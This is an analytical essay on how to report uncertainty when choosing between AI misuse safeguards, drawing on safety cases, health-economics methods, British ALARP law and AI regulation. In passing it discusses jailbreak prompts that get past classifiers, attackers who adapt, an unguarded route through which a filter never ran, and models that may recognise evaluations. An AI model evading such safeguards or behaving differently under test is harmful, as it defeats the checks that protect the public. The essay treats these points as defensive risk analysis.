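A safety case only has to show that risk is below a threshold, not rank safeguards against each other. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". A safety case can rest on the model's inability to do serious harm, but once a model has that ability, the case has to rely on safeguards.

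In an example by Clymer and colleagues that converts a red team's effort into an estimate of risk, the developer must notice a rising risk and change its deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. The example allows one month for this, which the researchers describe as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. The same safeguards could pass or fail depending on the period chosen. If risk is rising by 20% a month, a developer that needs one month has to start with risk at least 17% below the threshold, and one that needs three months has to start at least 42% below it.

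A decision maker may also want to know how confident to be that the case is right. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to assess this confidence for an argument that a model cannot assist with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify, though trying to do so could improve the argument. To make such numbers easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probability of each basic claim. They also proposed ways to decide which possible objections to investigate first and to explain the remaining doubt to executives.

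Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the main conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it, and that simple methods of combining the claims treat them as independent. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true and each has a 95% probability, the conclusion has only a 36% probability. For the conclusion to reach 90%, each claim would need about 99.5%. If the claims tend to be true or false together, the conclusion is more probable than if they were independent, but the analyst has to estimate how closely they are related.

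Even a sound confidence figure wouldn't show which safeguard is better. Suppose a safety case in the running example requires a safeguard to avert at least 4 units of harm. Safeguard A, which always averts 5, passes with 100% confidence, and safeguard B passes with 80%. If the requirement rises to 6 units, A is certain to fail and B still passes with 80% confidence. The ranking by confidence therefore depends on the threshold, and neither ranking accounts for cost.

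### Ratings in words

Company risk reports are even less precise. In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Its first general Risk Report, from the same month, covers several kinds of catastrophic risk and describes the threat, the safeguards and the overall level of risk for each. The August 2026 edition is organized similarly, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

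Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated three risks "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction, because the models had reached the top of the best tests. The rating for novel chemical and biological weapons was "low" with substantial uncertainty. Cyberattacks had no rating, although the commentary describes them as the main reason for changes in the report.

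Readers can't tell how far apart ratings such as "low" and "very low" are. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk rating in the summary of a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. In aviation, by contrast, Murray and colleagues cite an American rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. An engineer can calculate how much a new part contributes to that target. A safeguard that halved a "low" risk might leave the rating unchanged, so readers of the report wouldn't see its value.

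According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the August report sets out a formal model behind its misalignment rating, but its reasoning about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons is looser. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

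The August report also disclosed a gap in the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, the classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. No distribution for a filter's success rate would have covered this gap. Anthropic corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low" and now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

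An invented example shows how much such a gap can matter. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 10% of dangerous requests arrive through a route where it isn't running. In total, 14.5% get through, almost three times the expected 5%. A red team that tested only the protected route would still estimate 5%, and more attempts on that route would only make the estimate look more certain.

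## What is a rank probability worth when experts and models disagree?

In the running example, safeguard B's 80% probability of being best is simply the probability of the good state, which the example took as given. A real developer would have to get that figure from somewhere. If nobody has yet tried to get round B, it would probably ask experts. Suppose one expert puts the probability of the good state at 95% and another puts it at 40%. At λ = 1, their views lead to different choices:

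| | Probability that B is best | Mean net benefit of B | Mean net benefit of A | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 95% | 4.65 | 4 | B |
| Second expert | 40% | 0.8 | 4 | A |
| Both, weighted equally | 67.5% | 2.725 | 4 | A |

Neither expert believes the pooled figure of 67.5%. A reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether the experts disagreed sharply or both thought 67.5% was about right.

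A developer with no idea which expert to trust might still use 67.5% as its own probability of the good state. It would then choose A, because B has the higher mean only when that probability is above 6/7, or about 86%. To choose B, the developer would have to give the first expert more than 83% of the weight. Choosing B would also risk a larger average loss, 3.2 if the second expert is right, compared with 0.65 from choosing A if the first is right.

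The simulation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also weights its experts equally, but each draw uses only one expert, so an analyst could report separate results for each expert with almost no extra work.

### Is 80% false precision?

One objection to rank probabilities is that they make guesses look like measurements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the available data justified complex risk models. A very detailed model can give "a false sense of accuracy" when its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook. For example, most current models treat all their inputs as independent, although a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

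The usual reply is that a single figure rests on the same guesses. B's mean net benefit of 3.6 at λ = 1 depends on the 80%, so someone who rejects the 80% as a guess has to reject the 3.6 as well. Refusing to use numbers doesn't avoid the guess either, because a risk-neutral developer that chooses A at λ = 1 is acting as if the good state's probability were at most 86%, whether or not it has estimated that probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* adds that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard with a purely verbal assessment.

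This is a good defence of rank probabilities against point figures, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A reader can't tell from "80%" alone how much evidence is behind it. Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that experts on biological attacks have nothing similar, because almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated modern one. An analyst should therefore say where a probability came from. Reporting that two experts gave 95% and 40% is more honest and more useful than reporting only their average, 67.5%.

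### How far apart were the human and simulated experts?

Experts who understand both AI and cybersecurity are rare, and completing one risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work, according to Murray and colleagues. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* therefore relied on experts simulated by a language model, except for ransomware against small firms, where the researchers used both human and simulated experts and could compare them.

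The nine human experts made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again. The simulated experts were five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a description of a different cybersecurity expert to imitate. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' answers also implied a much larger increase in total harm from AI than the simulated experts' answers did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

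These results are compatible because the model multiplies its inputs. If two inputs are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of its original value. Experts can therefore agree closely on most inputs and still differ greatly on the total.

An error of this size could leave the order of safeguards by harm averted unchanged but make none of them look worth the money. If A and B each averted a tenth as much harm in the running example, A's net benefit at λ = 1 would be −0.5, and B's, even in the good state, would be −1.3. "No safeguard" would then have a 100% probability of being best, even though nobody's probabilities for the states had changed.

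The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This may have been because the five descriptions were too similar, in which case rank probabilities based on their answers would look too certain. The simulated experts were also sometimes inconsistent, giving a lower estimate for a more capable AI even though the instructions said it could do everything the less capable one could. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure. As models get better at recognising evaluations, their estimates may become less trustworthy.

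The human experts aren't a reliable standard either. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts also didn't consistently give the wider ranges one might expect when their estimates were far from the group's average (the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8). Murray and colleagues report that in an earlier test, the simulated experts' answers closely matched those of only one of two human groups, so the two human groups must have differed. No data directly link a benchmark score to the harm from real attacks, so the comparison can't show which experts were closer to the truth.

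### Can experts agree on every input and disagree about the result?

These experts answered narrow questions, such as how likely an attacker was to complete one step of an attack with a given AI's help, and the researchers used a model to combine their answers. This approach can hide disagreement about the model itself.

Suppose two experts agree that there are 100 attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The model gives an expected harm of $10 million and shows no disagreement. But the first expert thinks successful attacks will attract imitators and triple the number of attempts, and so expects $30 million of harm. The second thinks victims will improve their defences and halve the chance of success, and so expects $5 million. A filter that costs $4 million and halves the harm would have a net benefit of $1 million using the model's estimate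 of harm, $11 million using the first expert's and −$1.5 million using the second's.

Narrow questions are still useful because they make it easier to keep experts on the same scenario. Experts who estimate the total directly may have different attackers and victims in mind, so their answers can differ even when they agree about the facts. Narrow questions also show which steps contribute most to the harm, which helps when choosing a safeguard. However, experts may imagine different scenarios because the future is that uncertain. Fixing the scenario then removes that uncertainty from the result without making anyone better informed.

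A developer could ask each expert for the total as well as for the narrow estimates, then compare the expert's total with the one the model calculates from the same expert's narrow answers. A large gap would mean either that the expert disagrees with the form of the model or that the expert hadn't thought through what the narrow answers imply, and the developer could find out which in a few minutes by asking.

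### Attackers who adapt

Distributions based on past tests have a similar weakness, because a red team usually tests a safeguard before real attackers have had much reason to beat it. In the earlier example, the estimated success rate from red-team results was about 2%, and probably no higher than 3.8%. Suppose somebody publishes a prompt after release that gets past the classifier half the time, and a fifth of attackers start using it. The success rate would rise to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%, about three times the 3.8% upper figure.

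Adaptation can also change the order of the safeguards, since attackers have most reason to work on the one blocking them. Suppose a classifier and a vetting scheme cost the same. In tests, the classifier stops 90% of harm and vetting stops 60%. Once attackers adapt to the classifier, it stops only 40%, while vetting still stops 60%. Over the first year, the classifier averts more harm than vetting only if attackers take more than about five months to adapt. The tests can't measure how long adaptation will take, so a rank probability based on them alone could be close to 100% for the classifier and still be misleading.

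Attackers sometimes change their methods for other reasons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* gives the example of the ransomware group Clop, which used to steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A model based on the older attacks would overstate the value of any safeguard that works by preventing encryption.

Analysts could build adaptation into the model, but they would have to estimate how quickly attackers and defenders respond, usually with very little evidence. They could also keep the model simple and update it often. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe feared that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

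### Separate results for each expert and model

The simplest way to show disagreement is to report the rank probabilities and mean net benefits separately for each expert and each model. In the last example, an analyst could present one ranking from a model in which attackers adapt and another from a model in which they don't. The developer would then see that its choice depends on whether attackers adapt.

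Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the order may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. That would be a good reason to trust the order, provided the models are really different. Five models that all ignore adaptation would probably make the same mistake about the classifier.

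The main objection to reporting results separately is that it leaves readers with the hardest part, judging how plausible each result is. Nine experts and three models would produce 27 sets of rank probabilities, and a manager who already wanted B could quote whichever set favoured it. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* describes the same problem in health economics, where analysts usually show results under several alternative assumptions without formally indicating how plausible each one is. The choice of model can matter a great deal there, because models that are all plausible over a short trial may give very different results over a patient's lifetime.

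Averaging the models would give a single answer, but the analyst would have to choose weights. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted past weather well. Nobody can do this for catastrophic AI risks, because the catastrophes haven't happened. If the weights are equal, the average depends on which models are included, so someone could shift it by adding slightly altered copies of a favourite model. An average is still useful when reported next to the separate results, because it makes it harder to quote one expert as if there were no others.

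### At what point does the order flip?

An analyst can also report how much an input would have to change before a different option ranked best. Medical statisticians call this threshold analysis. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, ask how large the bias in the evidence would have to be to change a treatment decision, and what the new recommendation would be. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, developed methods to find the smallest change in the data that would change the decision. The approach is particularly useful when the evidence is poor. *Psychological interventions for harmful gambling*, a review of 52 trials of low or very low quality, used it to check whether the review's conclusions would hold despite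 flaws in the trials.

In the running example, B has the higher mean net benefit when the probability of the good state is above

(5λ + 1) ÷ 7λ.

This is about 86% at λ = 1 and 73% at λ = 10, and it never falls below 5/7, or about 71%, however large λ is. The second expert, at 40%, and a developer using the pooled 67.5% would therefore not choose B at any willingness to pay. The first expert would choose B whenever λ was above about 0.6. Arguing about λ is therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement in this case, and the developer should focus on finding out which state holds.

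*Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* suggests comparing the range in which a recommendation holds with the uncertainty in the estimate. At λ = 1, A is the better choice for any probability up to 86%. The experts' estimates run from 40% to 95%, so the recommendation could change depending on which estimate is used. The method needs a clear decision rule because the rule determines the probability at which the recommendation changes. A developer that chose whichever safeguard was most likely to be best would switch to B at 50% instead of 86%.

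Flip points don't require anyone to assign probabilities to an input's values, which avoids much of the dispute about false precision. For the same reason, they can't show how likely the order is to flip. The developer still has to judge whether the true value is beyond the flip point, although this may be easier than judging a whole distribution. Flip points also don't show how much better one option is than the other. For example, if the probability of the good state is 87%, B is better than A at λ = 1, but only by 0.09.

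Another problem is that an analyst normally calculates each flip point with the other inputs held fixed. With the original estimate of 80% and λ = 1 again, B overtakes A if the probability rises to 86%, or if the harm that B averts in the good state rises from 7 units to more than 7.5. Neither a probability of 83% nor 7.25 units of averted harm would be enough alone, but together they put B slightly ahead, at 4.02 against 4. A report that listed the two flip points separately would make A's lead look more secure than it is.

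### Choosing an option that does acceptably in many cases

In robust decision making, planners go further and look for an option that does acceptably across a wide range of cases, including ones that people consider unlikely. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Planners use it under deep uncertainty, which *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) defines as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how much each outcome matters or what the inputs are.

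The analyst runs the model for every option in many cases, then looks for what each option's failures have in common. The planners use this to improve the options, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and an action to take if it appears. Safeguard B fails only in cases where the good state has a low probability. If switching is quick and the first attacks would do little damage, a developer might install B but switch to A as soon as it sees a general method of getting round B.

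A simple version of the calculation uses 21 cases, in which the probability of the good state is 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. An option is acceptable if its mean net benefit is within 1 of the best option's. At λ = 1, A is acceptable in all 21 cases and B in only 6. The two experts could both accept A on this basis without settling their disagreement, because even the first expert thinks A is only 0.65 worse than B.

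A small change in an arbitrary standard of acceptability can turn the most robust option into the least robust one. If the developer requires a mean net benefit of at least 45 at λ = 10, A passes in every case, because its mean net benefit is always 49, and B passes in 7. If the requirement is 50, A fails in every case and B passes in 6.

Other measures of robustness can also favour different options. At λ = 1, a developer that compares worst outcomes would choose A, whose worst outcome is 4 against −2 for B, while one that compares best outcomes would choose B, whose best outcome is 5 against 4 for A. McPhail and colleagues attribute such differences to how much risk aversion each measure reflects, whether it uses an option's own performance or its shortfall against the best option, and whether it rewards high performance or low variation. A developer therefore has to decide what it wants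 before choosing a measure. If it calculates several and reports the one it likes, it can pick its conclusion, just as a manager can by quoting a favourite expert.

The choice of cases also involves judgement. Replacing the 21 cases with 11 that run from 50% to 100% makes B acceptable in 6 of 11 instead of 6 of 21. Counting cases in effect treats them as equally likely, so the method doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. But A is still acceptable in every case, so the order stays the same. In a hypothetical problem about a town that pollutes a lake, *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that the choice of cases had a large effect on the robustness scores but a relatively small one on the ranking.

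That result may not carry over to other problems. The same paper describes an airport planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better when the cases covered a narrow range of future demand, and an adaptive plan did better when they covered a wide one. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) found that the robustness rankings of water users changed with the method of choosing the cases. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found that, for a reservoir problem in Tanzania, the most robust solutions differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios. An analyst who ranks safeguards this way should repeat the count with a narrower and a wider set of cases, and the wider set should include attackers who adapt faster than any yet seen.

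## Should rank uncertainty replace point figures?

An analyst's choice of which figures to publish may determine which safeguard the developer installs. In simulations at λ = 1, safeguard A has a mean net benefit of 4 and a 20% probability of being best, while safeguard B has a mean of 3.6 and an 80% probability. The developer would probably choose A if shown only the means and B if shown only the probabilities.

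### Four ways to report the result

The most radical proposal is to print rank probabilities instead of point figures. Readers tend to sort options by their point figures and treat the order as fact. Adding an interval to each figure may not stop them, since the margin of error in the election experiment had no effect on people's judgements. A rank probability makes uncertainty about the order hard to miss. Epstein comes closest to this position, recommending that the probability of every rank be shown. But rank probabilities don't show how much is at stake, which may be the most important fact about the choice.

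NICE asks for both kinds of figure. Once an analyst has run the simulation, the probabilities take almost no extra work to add, and they show how certain the choice is. A mean lead of 0.4 could hold in every draw or, as with A and B, in only one draw in five. Wolff and colleagues also thought that decision makers need both probability of best and expected loss. However, readers may remember the 80% probability and overlook the 0.4 difference in means.

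A third option is to report means and expected losses without the probabilities. Eckermann and Willan prefer expected loss curves for risk-neutral decisions, and Ades and colleagues point out that nobody has a theory in which choosing by probability of best is optimal. A risk-neutral developer needs nothing more than these figures. But an expected loss of 0.8 could mean an 80% chance of losing 1 or a 1% chance of losing 80. The difference may not matter for a filter against petty fraud, but it could matter more than anything else in the report for a safeguard against biological attacks.

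The last position is to give no numbers where the evidence is thin. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They favour numerical estimates where possible, and think cyberattacks are a promising area for them because companies already report incidents and small harms will probably appear before large ones. For risks whose error bars would be "unacceptably large", they would describe scenarios instead. A scenario would be in the highest risk tier if it had fully come true, and in a lower tier if it had partly come true.

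This is a sensible way to describe the total level of risk, but the order of safeguards can be certain even when the total is very uncertain. In the earlier example of two equally priced versions of a filter, the new version was better however many incidents there were. An analyst could publish that order without estimating the total.

For AI safeguards, NICE's approach seems the best starting point, as long as the report gives the means and expected losses first and explains where the probabilities came from. If nobody can defend the probabilities, reporting flip points, such as the 86% at which B overtakes A, is better than leaving out the uncertainty.

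### Why the best safeguard may not be good enough

None of these reports would show whether a model is safe to release. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk mitigation as reducing risk until it is acceptable. A safety case serves that purpose, so it has to address how much harm would remain.

Suppose that there would be 10 units of harm without safeguards in either state, and that the developer can install A and B together as before. The harm remaining would be:

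| | Good state | Bad state | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safeguard A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safeguard B | 3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 5 | 2.2 |

At λ = 1, the package has an 80% probability of being best and the highest mean net benefit. But if a regulator will tolerate at most 2 units of expected harm, the package still isn't good enough, and the developer has to find another safeguard, restrict access further or withhold the model.

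A safety case needs to address uncertainty about how much harm a safeguard leaves, which rank probabilities don't measure. If the limit is 5 units, B passes on its mean of 4.4 but has a 20% chance of leaving 10. The regulator therefore has to say whether the limit applies only to the mean or the developer must also show that the harm is unlikely to exceed it. Touzet and colleagues outline a possible system in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events.

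Deciding which safeguards to add requires comparing them. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis for deciding where to spend money on reducing risk. A developer could first discard every option that leaves an intolerable risk, then rank the rest by net benefit.

### When may a developer refuse a safeguard?

Even when a risk is tolerable, British safety law usually requires employers and operators of dangerous plants to reduce it as far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a measure only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace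 safety regulator, explains that the presumption is therefore in favour of adopting the measure, even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from an association of pipeline operators, turns this into a formula. A measure isn't worth requiring if

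cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE has no general formula for the factor. It says its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of 2 for low risks to the public, 10 for high risks to the public, and up to 3 for risks to workers.

In the checklist's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the checklist's values for deaths and injuries, eliminating the risk is worth £8,200. If that figure is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

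A safeguard's benefit is λ times the harm it averts, so applying a disproportion factor is the same as multiplying λ by that factor. If an acceptability curve compares one safeguard with no safeguard, its value at the raised λ is the probability that the safeguard's cost is within the limit.

Suppose λ is normally 0.1. For safeguards A and B, each compared with doing nothing, the results are:

| Disproportion factor | Raised λ | Mean net benefit of A | Probability that A is worth its cost | Mean net benefit of B | Probability that B is worth its cost |
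|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0% | −1.44 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% | −0.32 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 100% | 3.6 | 80% |

B costs 2 and averts 7 units in the good state, so its curve jumps from zero to 80% at λ = 2/7, or about 0.286. The curve then stays at 80%, because B averts nothing in the bad state and so isn't worth its cost there at any willingness to pay. B averts 5.6 units on average, so its mean net benefit becomes positive at λ = 2/5.6, or about 0.357.

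If the regulator required only safeguards that were at least 95% likely to be worth their cost, it would never require B, even at a factor of 1,000. If it required every safeguard that was more than 50% likely to be worth its cost, it would require B at a factor of 3, where B's mean net benefit is still negative. Deciding by mean net benefit is more sensible than using either threshold, and it lets the developer refuse B at a factor of 3 but not at 10.

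The curve is more useful for judging how secure a refusal is. According to the checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. A cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor isn't a compelling reason to refuse, unless the analyst has already used the cautious extreme. In the chemical plant example, a £100,000 measure would be over the £82,000 limit, but the company would have a convincing case for refusing only if the measure cost more than about £246,000.

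An acceptability curve can express the same idea as a probability. Suppose the explosion rate has a lognormal distribution centred on the original estimate, with a 95% chance of lying between a third of that estimate and three times it. A cost of £100,000 then has a 36% chance of being within the limit, and a cost of £246,000 has a 2.5% chance. Since the owner has to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate, a regulator could reasonably reject a refusal with a 36% chance of being wrong and accept one with a 2.5% chance. British law sets no threshold for this chance, so a regulator that wanted one would have to choose it.

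The answer also depends on what the developer has already installed. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that HSE's hazardous installations inspectors compare costs and benefits relative to the baseline risk. With λ at 0.1 and no other safeguards, the developer can refuse B if the disproportion factor is below about 3.6. With A already installed, B averts only another 2.8 units on average, so the developer can refuse it if the factor is below about 7.1.

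An acceptability curve can't remove the rule's limits. HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for refusing a measure, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. Under the checklist, such an analysis also can't justify an intolerable risk. For new AI safeguards, there may be little established practice.

The checklist also excludes losses to other people. A classifier that wrongly refused a million harmless requests would cause its users a lot of trouble, but the developer could count only its own losses, such as cancelled subscriptions. That might suit a factory, where the neighbours gain little from the dangerous process and so would lose little if safeguards restricted it. For AI, this exclusion could understate the losses safeguards cause by ignoring the people who lose most from them.

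### What do existing standards require?

NICE's manual, last reviewed in March 2026, requires more than a ranking. Analysts must report mean costs, outcomes and cost-effectiveness ratios, along with the probability that the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY and the "error probability" that it isn't. Where appropriate, they should add the expected net health benefit, which is net benefit in units of health instead of money. NICE considers this particularly useful when there are several options or the differences between them are small. The manual's list of suitable displays includes acceptability curves but not expected loss curves.

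NICE also prefers the mean to come from a probabilistic analysis, unless the model is linear. Multiplying average inputs can give the wrong mean, as it did for the amateur and professional attackers, so someone who wants only a point figure may still have to simulate the uncertainty.

The report should show how far each flip point (NICE calls these switching values) is from the current best estimate. NICE warns against using flip points for an input that is highly correlated with other influential inputs. For example, a developer shouldn't report a flip point for a classifier's catch rate while holding its false refusal rate fixed.

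CHEERS 2022, a 28-item checklist for publishing economic evaluations in health, is less specific. It covers the distributions of inputs, the mean costs and outcomes, and the effect of uncertainty on the findings, but leaves the choice of display to researchers. The PRISMA extension for network meta-analysis recommends describing any extra summary measures, such as treatment rankings and SUCRA, but doesn't treat a ranking as a substitute for the estimated effects.

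The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to account for uncertainty, though not necessarily in numbers. Signing is voluntary and is one way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a probability distribution, a range or a word such as "moderate". When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The margin must account for the possibility that someone bypasses or disables a safeguard.

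Developers who sign the code must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model and gives the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. A list of flip points would be a natural way to give those conditions. The report must compare the risk with and without the safeguards, which would show how much harm they avert together. The code's rules on estimating and reporting risk don't require the cost of each safeguard or a ranking, so a developer could comply without showing that it chose its safeguards well.

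*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is less demanding. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't mention uncertainty in those assessments. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch", with a focus on transparency.

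### How could a developer misuse an uncertain ranking?

A developer may not be able to tell whether A or B is better, but that doesn't justify installing neither until it knows, although a developer that doesn't want to pay for a safeguard could argue that it does. Suppose the costs and benefits at λ = 1 recur every year. Waiting a year with no safeguard gives up the net benefit of 4 that A would certainly have provided. Even if the developer then learned for certain which state holds, it would gain only 0.8 a year on average, so it would need five years to make up the loss. If it can switch later at little cost, it would do better to install A while it investigates.

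The simplest remedy is to include "no safeguard" in every comparison. In this case, that option has an expected loss of 4.8 and no chance of being best, so doubt about A and B is no argument for doing nothing. But the developer might still get the answer it wants by choosing a λ below 0.2 or overstating the costs. The UKOPA checklist allows only the costs necessary for the measure, without "gold plating", and subtracts any savings, but an outsider may find it hard to check how many engineers a classifier needs.

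If a regulator required only safeguards that were 95% likely to be worth their cost, a reluctant developer would also have a good reason not to test B, which would stay at 80% without testing. The British rule puts the burden of proof on whoever refuses a safeguard, and the EU code's safety margin also makes doubt count against the developer, so both give the developer a reason to test. Under these rules, however, developers may have to pay for some safeguards that do nothing, as B does in the bad state.

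A developer can also influence the results by choosing which options to compare. As an earlier section showed, adding near-copies of B can lower each version's probability of best without changing their expected losses much. Leaving out a good rival does change expected loss. If a developer that favours B omits A and compares B only with doing nothing, B's expected loss falls from 1.2 to 0.4. Its probability of best is still 80%, and readers cannot tell from the table that a better option exists.

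Someone other than the developer should therefore help set the list, preferably before anyone sees the results. In one type of evaluation described in a consultation draft, NICE takes comparators from treatments its published guidance already recommends for the same patients. An AI regulator could start with the examples in the EU code, which include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. A developer that left one out would have to explain why. A fixed list can soon become outdated, though, and the developer will often know about promising new safeguards before the regulator does.

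A developer can also mislead people by quoting accurate figures selectively. "B is 80% likely to be best" is true at λ = 1 but is a poor reason to install B. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A misleading ranking might fall under this rule, but the developer could argue that it reported its simulation correctly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

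Agreeing on the form of the report in advance would make selective quoting easier to spot. A developer could still choose favourable inputs, so an independent expert would need access to the model and the reasons for each assumption.

### A specimen report

For a choice between A, B and no safeguard at λ = 1, a short report could read as follows.

We recommend installing safeguard A because it has the highest mean net benefit, 0.4 more than safeguard B. B would do slightly better than A in the good state but would avert no harm in the bad state.

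| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean net benefit | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Expected loss | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Net benefit in the good state | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Net benefit in the bad state | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Probability of best | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The recommendation would change if any one of these inputs rose above its flip point while the others stayed the same, because B would then have the higher mean net benefit. Smaller changes in several inputs at once could have the same effect.

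| Input | Current estimate | Flip point |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good state | 80% | 86% |
| Willingness to pay, λ | 1 | 1.67 |
| Harm that B averts in the good state | 7 | 7.5 |

The 80% is an assumption that no test supports. Learning which state holds before choosing would be worth up to 0.8. The estimates of each safeguard's probability of being best don't allow for errors in the form of the model.

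If 10 units of harm would occur without a safeguard, safeguard A would leave 5. The safety case must show separately whether this remaining risk is tolerable.
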